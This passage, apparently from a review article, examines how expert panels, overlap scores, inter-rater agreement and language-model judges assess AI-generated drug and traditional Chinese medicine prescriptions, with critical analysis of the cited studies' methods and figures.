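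Omissions are the hardest faults for raters to find because nothing on the page points to them. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by having a panel rate possible actions instead of the models' answers. The 29 physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 actions, such as starting a particular antibiotic at a particular dose. They judged how far the benefit outweighed the harm and how serious the harm would be if a doctor wrongly took the action or wrongly left it out. The researchers could then score any model against these ratings, including models released after the panel had finished.

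Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors, so a panel that reviews only the drugs listed would miss most of them. Individual models' recommendations risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The cases also cover tests, referrals and advice, so these aren't error rates for prescriptions alone.

### Two early panels

In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, Chase, Most and colleagues (2025) ran one of the more thorough early panels. They wrote eight intensive-care cases, gave four models one case as a worked example, and in autumn 2023 asked each model for a complete drug regimen for each of the other seven. Seven critical-care pharmacists reviewed all 28 regimens without knowing which model had produced them. They marked each drug "continue" or "discontinue" with a reason, noted whether each regimen contained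 anything life-threatening, and rated their overall agreement with it from 1 to 5.

| Model | Drugs the pharmacists would continue (mean) | Errors per regimen (median) | Overt errors per pharmacist, all seven regimens (median) | Reviews flagging a life-threatening item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.3% | 4.1 | 1 | 8 of 49 (16.3%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.7% | 4.6 | 2 | 19 of 49 (38.8%) |
| Llama-2-70b | 55.0% | 6.9 | 3 | 14 of 49 (28.6%) |
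| Claude-2 | 54.6% | 4.9 | 4 | 28 of 49 (57.1%) |

Most of the errors behind these high counts were suggestions for improvement. The pharmacists most often used the category of therapy optimisation, which includes choosing a twice-daily blood pressure drug when a once-daily one would do. Across all seven of GPT-4's regimens, the median pharmacist found 19 faults of this kind and one overt error.

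The error count was also a poor guide to danger, since Llama-2 had the most errors but the pharmacists flagged life-threatening items more often for GPT-3.5 and Claude-2. The percentages reported for these flags are shares of the 49 reviews each model received (seven pharmacists times seven cases), although the abstract describes them as shares of regimens. Three of GPT-4's seven regimens and all seven of Claude-2's had an item that at least one pharmacist flagged as life-threatening.

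In one of the worst errors, a model ordered 250 mL of 23.4% saline for a patient with raised pressure in the skull, when doctors typically give 30 mL. Models also copied drugs from the current medication list without assessing whether the patient needed them, and they often failed to adjust doses for kidney function. GPT-4 added steroids for one patient in septic shock but not for another who was on more drugs to support blood pressure.

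The pharmacists based their decisions on a list of correct drugs that a panel had agreed on beforehand by majority vote, so a model could be marked down for choosing a defensible alternative. No doctors wrote regimens for the same cases, so there is no way to tell how many complaints human prescriptions would have drawn. All four models are long out of date.

Zhou and colleagues' five experts gave the team's model, TCM-FTP, an average of 4.08 out of 5 for how well the herbs suited the symptoms and 4.03 for how well they suited each other. GPT-4 got 2.93 and 2.96, even though it matched very few of the doctor's herbs. This panel also didn't score the doctor's own prescriptions, so the model's scores can't be compared with a doctor's.

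Zhou and colleagues concluded that general models need further training on specialist records before they can prescribe herbs well. A much larger panel has since scored three models trained on traditional Chinese medicine far below the best general models.

### Sixteen models against sixty TCM physicians

In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, Xie, Tang and colleagues collected 349 outpatient records from 62 hospitals and chose 60 as representative. They gave all 60 to 12 general language models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and to four models built for TCM. They also recruited 60 practising TCM physicians with an average of 13.5 years' experience. Each physician took six cases, so every case had reports from six physicians.

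Models and physicians worked from the same written record and filled in the same template. The five senior experts then scored the shuffled reports from 1 to 5 on these nine dimensions:

- TCM diagnosis, syndrome and Western diagnosis
- treatment principle
- prescription, ingredients and amount
- directions for use
- medical advice

DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 0.667 points above the physicians across the nine dimensions, followed by Claude Opus 4 at 0.629 and GPT-5 at 0.627. DeepSeek-R1 outscored the physicians' average in 58 of the 60 cases. It also outscored 5.7 of the six individual physicians per case on average, so a few poor physician reports can't explain its lead. The models' advantage tended to be larger on the harder cases.

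The largest gains were in medical advice and directions for use, where several models scored more than a point above the physicians. On syndrome, prescription and ingredients, the leading models matched or passed the physicians. Only three of the nine dimensions concern what goes into the formula, so the 0.667 mostly reflects the other six. Physicians writing up a case may also leave out advice that they would give a patient in person.

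### What those models prescribed

The well-rated prescriptions differed noticeably from the physicians'. Most of the leading general models used more herbs and a higher total dose than the physicians, and GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4 were among those that differed most. The share of prescriptions containing liquorice was 26 percentage points higher for the models than for the physicians, and the share containing codonopsis, a common tonic, was 22 points higher. Physicians were slightly more likely to use aconite and dried ginger.

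Models and physicians prescribed different doses even when they chose the same herb. In 37 cases where both prescribed bupleurum, the models' average dose was 7.56 g higher. The models' doses of rehmannia, salvia and Chinese yam were about 3 g lower. The comparisons don't show which dose was better for the patient, but differences this large could change a formula's effect.

The models sometimes added expensive herbs such as ginseng and dendrobium, or ingredients from protected animals, such as pangolin scales. The physicians usually wrote shorter and cheaper formulas. The models often treated each symptom separately instead of finding one syndrome that explained them all. They also tended to present their answer as final, while the physicians planned to adjust the treatment at a follow-up visit.

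Xie and colleagues also found invented facts in the models' answers. In a kidney case, GPT-5 added atrial fibrillation and a history of anticoagulant treatment. For a patient with a cough and an obstructed throat, Gemini 2.5 Pro added insomnia to the diagnosis and prescribed fried jujube seed to treat it. They describe such errors as common but don't count them, so the rate can't be compared with the physicians'.

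Three of the TCM models made cruder errors. BianCang gave 42 of its 60 patients the same diagnosis, including one with kidney disease and one with metastatic breast cancer. HuatuoGPT-2 prescribed the same decoction, Tianma Gouteng, in 32 of 60 cases. The raters easily noticed these errors, and the three models almost never outscored the physicians.

### How far to trust the result

The physicians could choose cases in their own specialty, but this may not have helped them much. Eleven of the 60 were paediatricians, and the youngest patient was 26. Another 18 practised acupuncture or tuina (therapeutic massage), and there were no musculoskeletal or pain cases. Nearly half the physicians were probably prescribing outside their daily work, so beating this group is a weaker result than beating 60 herbal specialists would be.

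Each expert gave 11,880 scores across 1,320 reports, 360 written by physicians and the rest by 16 models. At that volume, an expert probably can't weigh every dose, which gives reports that look thorough an advantage. This may be why longer formulas with unusual doses still scored well. The raters also had the patient's original treatment for reference.

One of the 16 models, BenCao, came from the same research group, and Xie helped to develop it. BenCao was built from GPT-4o, and the paper presents it as an improvement. It had a better average rank than GPT-4o but outscored the physicians in fewer cases, 46 compared with 50. The conflict of interest can't explain the main result, since BenCao finished well below the top models.

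The models were those available on 1 September 2025, and much stronger ones have followed. The newer models would probably get higher ratings, but that wouldn't show that they had stopped overprescribing, because the 2025 models overprescribed and were still rated well.

### Counting what doctors cross out and what they add

Streiffer, Press and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, used a design that is easier to interpret than a rating scale. They trained a model on records from a US health system to predict the diagnoses and orders a clinician would enter at a visit. The orders were mainly laboratory tests, imaging and referrals, so the study doesn't directly test drug prescribing. They also trained a second version further on the records of 25 clinicians whom colleagues had nominated as skilled diagnosticians.

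Ten primary-care clinicians each reviewed 80 visits, for a total of 799 after one record was lost. For each visit they saw a single list, which came at random from one of the two models or from the clinician who had treated the patient. They marked each item they disagreed with and wrote in anything missing. The visit's score was the number of items marked plus the number added. The team had decided in advance to call a model equivalent to clinicians if its average score was within one item per visit of the clinicians' average.

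Diagnoses passed this test. All three sources had a median of one disagreement per visit, and the models averaged about 0.3 more than the clinicians. However, a margin of one item is generous when the median is also one.

The two models' orders averaged 1.3 and 1.4 more disagreements per visit than the clinicians', largely because the models ordered too much. Their lists had medians of six and eight orders, compared with four for the clinicians.

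In at least three-quarters of visits, the reviewers added no missing orders, whichever source the list came from. Yet they typically rejected only one of the first model's six orders, so they accepted about five, compared with four on the real clinicians' lists. They therefore seem to have accepted some orders that they wouldn't have added if the list had left them out. If reviewers treat drugs the same way, a panel that reads finished prescriptions will be lenient towards unnecessary drugs.

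### A panel without patients

In *Role of Large Language Models in Patient Safety* (Valerio Netto, 2026), 34 Brazilian physicians rated answers from six models, including ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The panel was larger than most and ranged from junior doctors to specialists with more than 20 years' experience, but it rated only 24 answers, one from each model to each of four questions. Three questions were general, such as when not to take ibuprofen. The fourth was about the best daily dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, for a 52-year-old man with high blood pressure.

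The physicians scored each answer from 1 to 5 for consistency with known information, focus, coherence, completeness and detail, without reference answers. One model, identified only as "LLM6" in the results, scored highest for consistency (4.49), coherence (4.18), detail (4.16) and completeness (3.84), and the paper recommends it for prescribing. These scores are not enough to justify that recommendation, because four of the five criteria measure how clear and full an answer is, and none of the five measures whether following it would harm the patient.

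The metformin question omits the patient's kidney function, which a prescriber needs before setting a dose. A careful answer would ask for it, but a confident answer with a specific dose might well score higher for detail.

### What newer models have shown

Panels now regularly rate models above clinicians on written cases. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a study from Kenya, clinicians averaged 2.86 out of 5 for following medical guidelines, while the models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72. The clinicians also scored lower on omissions and on the severity of possible harm. Some of this gap may come from how little busy clinicians write down, because raters who see only written answers can't tell brevity from poor judgement.

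Intensive care is a better test of progress because early results there were poor. In *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026), three intensive-care physicians replayed patients' records, paused whenever they wanted to ask a system called ICUGuardian a question, and rated its answers. They judged 93.7% of the answers at least basically usable and raised safety concerns about 2.4%. The same language model working as a single agent drew safety concerns on 8.2% of its answers, so the software around the model made a large difference.

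Those rates aren't directly comparable with the 16.3% to 57.1% from 2023, because the physicians judged answers to questions while the pharmacists judged whole regimens. Even so, the physicians considered only 44.0% of ICUGuardian's answers directly usable.

A system that suggests correct actions more often can also suggest harmful ones more often. *RealICU* (2026) compares a more elaborate intensive-care agent, running on GPT-5.4, with a simpler system that looks up relevant parts of the record. The agent scored more than 20 points higher at including a correct action among its top five suggestions, but its rate of harmful suggestions was about twice as high (0.473 versus 0.234). Of 394 harmful cases, 135 involved blood pressure and the drugs that support it, and 54 involved anticoagulants. The agents tended to recognise part of a syndrome and propose the whole standard treatment before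 ruling out reasons not to give it.

### Which parts of a prescription rate well

Panels give their best ratings to the parts that depend least on the individual patient. The experts in Xie and colleagues' study preferred the models most clearly on advice and directions for use. The Brazilian physicians gave the highest and most consistent scores to the answers about ibuprofen. In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, 62 health professionals rated model-written instructions for taking prescribed medicines. ChatGPT-4.0 got a median overall score of 88.4. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, got 66.5, or 79.9 with access to patient leaflets, but that improvement wasn't statistically significant.

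Experts gave mixed ratings to the models' choice of treatment. The best general models of 2025 were rated as highly as physicians or higher for herbal prescriptions. In 2023, the pharmacists who reviewed intensive-care prescriptions would have stopped a third to nearly half of the drugs the models proposed.

Expert panels give low ratings to doses generated for a particular patient. In the Brazilian study, the metformin question had the lowest scores for completeness and detail, and adjusting doses for kidney function was a recurrent failure in intensive care. Kidney dosing remains a problem. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) describes inaccurate and inconsistent dosing recommendations for patients with kidney impairment.

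Models also tend to recommend too much. Xie and colleagues' models wrote longer formulas than the physicians, Streiffer and colleagues' models ordered more tests, and the agents in *RealICU* proposed whole bundles of treatment. Models also omit things that matter. According to the review *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, 19 of 31 studies reported clinically incomplete answers and 10 reported unsafe recommendations.

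Panels also examine dose less than any other part of a prescription. TCM-FTP's experts had no scale for it, and *Syndrome, Synergy, and Safety* uses a single score for herbs and doses together, so the right herbs at a harmful dose could still get a middling score. A clinic choosing a tool should ask for separate dose ratings, because a good overall average may contain almost no information about dose.

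## How far experts agree with each other and with the recall scores

Expert ratings and overlap scores can differ widely for the same prescriptions. Nie and colleagues tested their herbal prescribing system on 50 real patients with community-acquired pneumonia whose records they had kept out of training. Its herb F1 against the prescriptions of the patients' own doctors was 33.8%, or roughly three matching herbs in a ten-herb formula. Ten TCM physicians who reviewed the generated prescriptions judged 74% of them pharmacologically correct and acceptable, and gave average scores out of 10 of 8.0 for consistency and 8.6 for both rationality and usability.

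An older system shows a similar gap. Hou, Song and colleagues (2023), in *TCM Prescription Generation via Knowledge Source Guidance Network*, reported an F1 of 30.0%. Four doctors gave its prescriptions for 500 cases an average of 7.7 out of 10. Half the marks were for the herbs' effectiveness and half for how well they combine.

Nie and colleagues attribute the gap to the overlap score, which counts only exact matches and so penalises formulas clinically similar to the doctor's. In *Syndrome, Synergy, and Safety*, Chen and colleagues go further, saying two prescriptions can share no herbs and both be reasonable. TCM calls this *tong bing yi zhi*, "different treatments for the same disease". The other explanation is that the physicians were lenient. A finished list of plausible herbs is easy to accept, and the reviewers in the primary-care study by Streiffer and colleagues seem to have accepted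 orders they wouldn't have added themselves.

Both explanations are probably partly true, but a clinic needs to know how much each contributes. If many formulas suit each patient, a system with an F1 of 34% may be good enough to use under supervision. If the reviewers were lenient, more than a quarter of its prescriptions may be unsuitable.

### Clues in the pneumonia audit

The published figures contain some evidence that the physicians scored leniently. They accepted 74% of the prescriptions and gave an average of 8.6 out of 10 for rationality. Even if every accepted prescription had scored 10, the rejected ones would still have averaged 4.6. If the accepted ones averaged a more realistic 9, the rejected ones averaged about 7.5, which is high for prescriptions the physicians wouldn't accept.

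Nie and colleagues also report two looser checks. The physicians judged the prescription correct and the primary herbs were correct in 83.7% of cases, and they judged the prescription correct and more than half of the herbs were correct in 89.4%. "Correct" can't mean only that a herb matched one the treating doctor prescribed. If the system wrote as many herbs as the doctor, as it did in the team's main experiments, then matching more than half of them in 89.4% of cases would give an average F1 of at least 45%. The actual figure was 33.8%, so the physicians must have counted many herbs as correct that the treating doctor hadn't prescribed. Some of these were surely sound substitutes, but the figures don't show how many.

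The physicians judged 74% to 89% of the prescriptions good, depending on the question they answered. Nie and colleagues warn that the higher figures don't mean all the herbs and doses were right.

The simplest way to separate the two explanations would have been to mix the treating doctors' own prescriptions, unlabeled, into the audit. If the reviewers had accepted only 75% of those, the system's 74% would be about the approval rate doctors get from each other. If they had accepted 98%, the system would be clearly worse than the doctors.

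The researchers could test directly how lenient the reviewers are by showing them prescriptions that the system wrote for other patients in the group. All 50 patients had pneumonia, so a generic pneumonia formula might pass for most of them. High marks for the swapped prescriptions would mean that the reviewers were checking whether the formula suited the disease and paying little attention to the patient.

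The researchers could also compare the two measures case by case. If rejected and accepted prescriptions had the same average F1, overlap would not help predict which prescriptions a physician would reject.

### Overlap is better at ranking systems

Hou and colleagues also had their four doctors rate five other systems. The doctors' scores below are averages over all four.

| System | Herb F1 (%) | Doctors' score (out of 10) |
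|---|---|---|
| Coverage-Soft-Model | 13.6 | 3.6 |
| KDHR | 17.1 | 3.6 |
| PTM | 17.3 | 4.6 |
| Herb-Know | 25.0 | 5.4 |
| TPGen | 25.2 | 5.5 |
| Hou and colleagues' system | 30.0 | 7.7 |

F1 and the doctors' scores put the systems in the same order, apart from a tie at the bottom, so a developer choosing among these systems by F1 would have picked the same one as the doctors. But the sizes of the gaps don't match. KDHR and PTM are almost level on F1 but a full point apart in the doctors' scores. The paper's own system leads TPGen by less than five points of F1, yet the doctors scored it 40% higher.

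The doctors also used the scale differently. One of the four gave each of the six systems its highest average score and another gave each its lowest, and their averages for the same system differed by up to 1.2 points. If only the generous doctor had rated one system and only the strict doctor another, the comparison could easily have been wrong.

The cases probably also made the prescriptions easier to approve. The team collected 115,450 pairs of symptoms and prescriptions, of which 80,420 came from ancient medical books and only 1,265 from clinical records. The system received a short list of symptoms, without the history or test results that might rule out a formula.

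### Correcting agreement for chance

A panel's verdict carries more weight if its members reach it independently, and researchers usually measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa. Suppose two doctors each review the same 100 generated prescriptions. They both accept 70 and both reject 12, while the first doctor alone accepts 10 and the second alone accepts 8. They agree on 82 of 100, but kappa is only about 0.46 because it discounts the agreement expected by chance.

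But two doctors who accept most prescriptions will often agree by luck. The first accepts 80% overall and the second 78%. If they decided independently of the prescription, they would both accept 0.80 × 0.78 = 62.4% of the time and both reject 0.20 × 0.22 = 4.4% of the time, so they would agree on 66.8% by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.82 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668) = 0.46

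A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less. With a kappa of 0.46, the first doctor rejects 20 prescriptions and the second rejects 22, but only 12 are the same, so each doctor lets through at least 40% of the prescriptions the other rejects.

Kappa also depends on how many prescriptions are acceptable in the first place. The raw agreement is 82% in every row of this table:

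| Both accept | Both reject | Split | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 41 | 9 and 9 | 0.64 |
| 70 | 12 | 10 and 8 | 0.46 |
| 80 | 2 | 9 and 9 | 0.08 |

As systems improve and raters accept nearly everything, kappa can drop sharply even if the raters are as careful as before. A panel should therefore publish the rating counts along with kappa.

The pneumonia audit's figure of 74.0 ± 2.5% doesn't show how far the physicians agreed on individual prescriptions. If the 2.5 points are the spread among the ten physicians, each accepted about 37 of the 50 prescriptions, give or take one or two, but not necessarily the same ones. Two physicians who each rejected 13 could have rejected the same 13, or they could have rejected entirely different ones and agreed on only 24 of the 50.

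### Agreement on drug advice

In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), a study in conventional medicine, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues took 70 consecutive questions that clinicians, nearly all of them physicians, had sent to a drug information centre at a German university hospital. Most were about interactions, contraindications and doses for particular patients. Three evaluators compared the centre's answers with ChatGPT 3.5's. The evaluators had one, four and 23 years of professional experience, and the most experienced was a clinical pharmacologist.

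The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which serves the same purpose as kappa but works for more than two raters. The results varied enormously with the question:

| Judgement | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Which answer is better | 0.943 |
| Quality of information (1 to 5) | 0.789 |
| Whether the answer contains wrong information | 0.486 |
| Quality of language (1 to 5) | −0.160 |

The evaluators agreed almost perfectly that the physicians' answers were better, preferring them in 69, 68 and 70 of the 70 cases. The alpha of 0.943 depends on how these choices were recorded. It fits a calculation based on the random labels "A" and "B" that the researchers gave the answers, where chance agreement is about 50%. If they had instead recorded each choice as "physician" or "chatbot", chance agreement would have been about 97%, because nearly every choice was "physician", and alpha would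 have been about −0.01.

Agreement on factual errors matters more for safety, and it was poor. The evaluators found wrong information in 46%, 33% and 56% of ChatGPT's answers, and in 6%, 7% and 17% of the physicians'. The most experienced evaluator found the highest rate in both groups. Part of the difference arose because the evaluators sometimes counted an omission as an error. A published error rate therefore depends a good deal on who reviews the answers, and a junior panel will probably find fewer errors, which makes the system look safer.

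The pharmacists who reviewed intensive-care regimens in 2023 also disagreed about which ones were dangerous. They flagged three of GPT-4's regimens as life-threatening, but 13 of the 21 reviews of those regimens contained no such flag. A panel of one or two pharmacists might not have flagged any of them.

### Two raters and 100 herbal cases

Chen and colleagues measured agreement between two TCM professionals who rated prescriptions from Mistral-24B, the model with the best automatic scores in their study. The professionals scored its output on 100 cases after each of four training stages, using a scale from 1 to 5. They saw the four versions as systems A to D in random order. Kappa was 0.77, which the team calls substantial agreement.

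That one figure covers all five rating dimensions, so strong agreement on whether the reasoning was coherent could hide weak agreement on safety. Standard kappa also counts ratings of 4 and 5 as the same amount of disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for close ratings, but Chen and colleagues don't specify which version they used.

The table lists the experts' ratings of each model beside the herb F1 that the team's original scoring program computed for it on the full test set.

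| Training stage | Adequacy of herbs and doses | Safety | Herb F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription only | 4.7 | 3.9 | 0.55 |
| Explains its reasoning | 4.3 | 4.2 | 0.26 |
| Adjusts at follow-up visits | 4.5 | 4.1 | 0.26 |
| Trained on forbidden pairs | 4.6 | 4.8 | 0.28 |

Chen and colleagues write that the versions with reasoning "consistently outperform" the plain one on adequacy, but the plain version has the highest score in their table. They then suggest that the plain version has a "slight" advantage because long explanations sometimes distract from the choice of herbs.

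The F1 scores don't predict the experts' ratings. The original scoring program misread longer outputs and halved the F1 when the model added explanations, while the experts lowered their adequacy rating by only 0.4. The corrected F1 is higher for the version with explanations, even though the experts rated that version lower. Doses may explain the difference, since the experts judged them and F1 doesn't measure them.

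The team planned to calculate the correlation between its automatic scores and the experts' ratings. It does not report that correlation, but it concludes that the expert evaluation validates the automatic metrics.

The rule checker passed the plain version's prescriptions, but the experts gave them only 3.9 for safety. Misreading is unlikely to explain the difference, because that version writes a simple list of herbs that the checker can read well. The experts may have objected to something the checker doesn't cover.

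The raters may also have responded to the text around the prescription. The versions that include an explanation end with a safety statement, such as a claim to have checked the traditional lists and found no forbidden combination. In one of the team's example cases, all four versions prescribe the same seven herbs at the same doses, and three add such a statement. A rater who gives those three a higher safety score is rating the statement, since the prescriptions are identical. The statement might be useful if it reflected a real check, but a language model can write it without making one.

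Despite the random labels, the raters could also tell the plain version from the others at a glance, since it was the only one without an explanation. The team says it sampled 50 initial visits and 50 follow-up visits from the test set, but it lists as a limitation that the test set contains only initial visits.

### How differently doctors prescribe for the same patient

Disagreement between doctors limits how high a system's overlap score can be. Suppose every doctor would give a certain patient ten herbs. Four are the same for all doctors, and each doctor picks the other six at random from 18 that would work equally well. Two doctors then share, on average, 4 + 6 × 6/18 = 6 herbs, an F1 of 0.6. Even a perfect system that also prescribes ten herbs can't beat 0.6 on average, because any six it picks from the 18 have the same chance of matching.

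For 0.34 to be the ceiling, the doctors would have to differ far more, for example by sharing only two herbs and picking the other eight from a pool of about 46. That seems like a lot of variation for patients who all have pneumonia, so prescribing differences alone probably don't explain the audit's low F1.

The direct way to measure the ceiling on recall scores is to have several doctors prescribe independently for the same patients and score their prescriptions against each other. The study of 60 traditional Chinese medicine physicians by Xie and colleagues collected six physicians' prescriptions for each case, which would suit this comparison. In conventional prescribing, the usual scoring by drug class would hide some of the variation between doctors.

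Hua and colleagues trained Lingdan-V2 to match doctors' prescriptions, using cases from 1, 5, 10 or 20 physicians. The more physicians they included, the less the reward rose. Changing the training settings didn't solve this problem in the ten-physician version.

The likely mechanism is that when two physicians treat similar patients with different formulas, herbs rewarded in one case go unrewarded in the next, so the model can only learn a compromise that matches neither physician well. Hua and colleagues describe this as a tension between diversity of expertise and consistency of reward. Their final training data came from six physicians, although more than 40 had contributed cases.

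This is indirect evidence about how much doctors differ. Physicians in the larger pools may also have treated different diseases or kept records in different styles, and either would make the reward harder to raise. The experiments don't show that the single-physician model prescribes better. It may have learned one person's habits, which a clinic would adopt by using the model.

DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B, three large models from different companies, scored F1s of 32.3, 31.9 and 32.7 on the prescription task of a public benchmark. The much smaller Lingdan model scored 37.0 after training on agreement with doctors, so the large models' scores are not the upper limit for the task.

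In *From Physician Expertise to Clinical Agents*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried to preserve the differences between physicians by training a small model, Med-Shicheng, on the cases and writings of five eminent practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine (TCM), each with a distinctive method. Eighteen TCM doctors, each a student or apprentice of one of the five, rated the answers of eight models without knowing which model wrote them. Afterwards the doctors agreed that some general models reasoned well in TCM terms but departed clearly from their teachers' ways of diagnosing and prescribing. A prescription can therefore satisfy general TCM theory and still look wrong to a follower of a particular school.

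In this study, overlap and expert opinion didn't rank the models alike. On cases from Gu Xiaohong, one of the five, the raters gave DeepSeek-R1 and Med-Shicheng the highest scores for similarity to Gu's practice (6.2 and 6.1 out of 10). The team also asked models to prescribe for patients from a clinical trial of Gu's formula and measured the herb overlap:

| Model | Herb overlap with Gu's trial formula |
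|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.3 |
| GPT-5 | 38.4 |
| Med-Shicheng | 37.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.8 |

The two models that Gu's students found most similar to Gu had the lowest overlap of these five. This reversal may be partly noise, because the two tests used different patients and most of the gaps in overlap are small compared with the variation between patients. Still, the neat ranking in Hou and colleagues' table came from systems with widely spaced scores. Overlap is a much less reliable guide to expert preference among strong models with similar scores.

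### What can sway the raters

Blinding often fails. Krichevsky and colleagues deleted giveaway sentences such as "I am an artificial intelligence" and shuffled the answers, but their three evaluators still identified ChatGPT's answer in 69, 70 and 70 of the 70 cases. Length alone was a strong clue, since ChatGPT's median answer was 186 words and the physicians' was 77. Asking raters to guess the source takes little time, and without that check readers can't tell whether the blinding worked.

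Raters' opinions of AI can influence their scores when they know the source. Krichevsky and colleagues cite research in which people rated medical advice lower when it carried an AI label, a tendency called algorithm aversion, and concede that it may have affected their evaluators. It is unlikely to explain the whole result, because ChatGPT also made factual errors. It described tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, as a sedative, and Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller.

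The same paper mentions a Danish study with almost the opposite outcome, in which raters judged ChatGPT 3.5's answers to clinicians' medication questions to be as good as or better than the physicians' in 39 of 49 cases. The raters were neither blinded nor independent, so knowing that an answer came from AI evidently doesn't always lower its rating. The same model did well in 80% of comparisons in one hospital system and almost none in another, so the choice of raters and questions must matter a great deal. Both studies tested a model that is now long out of date.

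Researchers often serve as raters in their own studies. All three German evaluators were authors of the paper, and the physicians' answers came from the university where several authors work. The authors argue that the study needed evaluators with specific levels of experience, and that leaving them off the paper would have misrepresented their contribution. That is a fair reason to credit the evaluators as authors, but outsiders with the same experience could have done the rating.

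In the study by Luo and colleagues, Gu is both a corresponding author and one of the five physicians whose practice the model imitates. Gu's students rated those cases, and half the marks were for similarity to the teacher. Students are the right people to judge that similarity, but their scores are weak evidence that a prescription would suit the patient.

Long, fluent text can raise or lower an AI's score. Krichevsky and colleagues compare their findings with those of Ayers and colleagues, who had raters judge answers to patients' questions on a public forum. The chatbot's answers there were about four times as long as the physicians', and the raters scored them higher for quality and empathy. The German evaluators preferred the short answers, and the TCM doctors in the Med-Shicheng study complained that general models' answers were redundant and verbose. Specialists reading answers to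 technical questions may have less patience with padding than people rating replies to the public. Length affects a score meant to measure the treatment, and presenting every prescription as a plain list of items and doses would remove most of this effect.

### Language models as substitute judges

Expert time is the main limit on panel size, so researchers have tried using language models as raters. Luo and colleagues tested this alongside their 18 doctors. Each answer had seven parts, including the syndrome, the treatment principle and the prescription, and often exceeded 1,500 tokens (word fragments). GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored every part, with the teacher's own answer as a reference.

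The judges and the doctors broadly agreed on which models were strong and which were weak, but they ranked the strong ones differently. On cases from Qin Bowei, one of the five physicians, the doctors placed Med-Shicheng second on almost every dimension, while both judges placed it fourth. Luo and colleagues conclude that the judges rely on general TCM knowledge and miss what is distinctive about a particular physician.

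That may be right, but the comparison isn't quite fair to the judges. The doctors gave half their marks for similarity to the teacher, while the judges averaged scores for the seven parts of the answer. Two groups of doctors using those marking schemes might also have disagreed.

A judge model may also favour its own answers. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-5 gave its own answers the highest scores on cases from three of the five physicians, while DeepSeek-V3.2 showed no such preference. Their detailed figures for one of those three, Du Huaitang, weaken the claim. GPT-5 scored its own answers 2.76 points higher in total than Med-Shicheng's, but it scored DeepSeek-R1's 2.86 points higher than Med-Shicheng's, so it ranked itself second. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave GPT-5's answers a larger lead over Med-Shicheng's, 5.30 points. GPT-5 gave nearly all the answers high scores, which could look like self-preference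 to someone who saw only its scores for its own.

A judge that compares each prescription with one doctor's reference answer rewards copying, just as herb F1 does, so its scores can't independently confirm the overlap scores. HuatuoGPT2-7B, an older medical model, reproduced Du's prescription and treatment principle word for word in over half of the test cases, probably because it had seen those cases in training. The rest of its answers were mostly wrong, but DeepSeek-V3.2 still gave it the best prescription scores of any model on Du's cases, which lifted its total above those of much stronger models.

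Luo and colleagues recommend keeping physicians in the process whenever there is no reference answer. Stronger models have appeared since GPT-5 and may well judge better. Researchers could test this by having a newer model accept or reject individual prescriptions without seeing the reference, calculating its kappa with each doctor, and comparing that with the kappa between the doctors.

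## Experiments with clinicians who decide with AI suggestions at hand

Overlap scores and expert ratings measure a tool's output before any clinician has changed it. In decision support, the clinician also affects what reaches the patient, so a high score for the tool alone is weak evidence that the final decisions will be good.

Suppose a pharmacist judges 80% of prescriptions correctly, a tool classifies 90% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 72% of prescriptions, both are wrong on 2%, and they disagree on the other 26%, where one of them is right. A pharmacist who could always tell which one was right would score 98%. Always deferring to the tool would give a score of 90%, and choosing the wrong answer whenever they disagreed would give 72%, which is worse than the 80% the pharmacist scores without the tool.

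A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, cited in the trade magazine Medical Economics, found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. One likely reason is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms, which is strongest among highly trained experts. But a clinician who trusts the tool more will also accept more of its mistakes.

### How researchers test the pair

In a crossover study, every clinician works both with and without the tool. Each clinician is compared with themselves, so a small group can be enough. But clinicians remember cases and learn from the tool, so researchers leave a gap between the two rounds or use new cases, which may be easier or harder than the old ones. Randomly assigning clinicians to separate groups avoids this problem but takes more participants, because clinicians differ widely in skill.

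Neither design reveals much about the effects of bad advice if the tool is seldom wrong. A tool that is right 98.5% of the time makes about three mistakes in 200 checks. Researchers who want to measure automation bias therefore plant errors, for example by rewriting the tool's answers or writing fake ones. The best of these experiments also include clinicians who get no advice, because without them a study can show that bad advice is worse than good advice, but not that it is worse than none.

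### Checking outpatient prescriptions

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, tested using a language model to check prescriptions that doctors at a Chinese teaching hospital had already written. They ran Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on the hospital's own server to keep patient data in the building. For each drug code it recognised, the software added the relevant parts of the official package insert to the model's instructions.

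Two junior pharmacists with one to two years' experience reviewed 213 prescriptions in two rounds, two weeks apart. One judged each prescription alone and the other judged it with the model's alerts on screen. Two supervising pharmacists who hadn't seen any of the results set the reference standard, and a more senior colleague settled their disagreements. They found 62 prescriptions inappropriate.

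| | Pharmacists alone | Model alone | Pharmacists with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate prescriptions caught (of 62) | 34 | 62 | 61 |
| Appropriate prescriptions wrongly flagged (of 151) | 9 | 15 | 5 |
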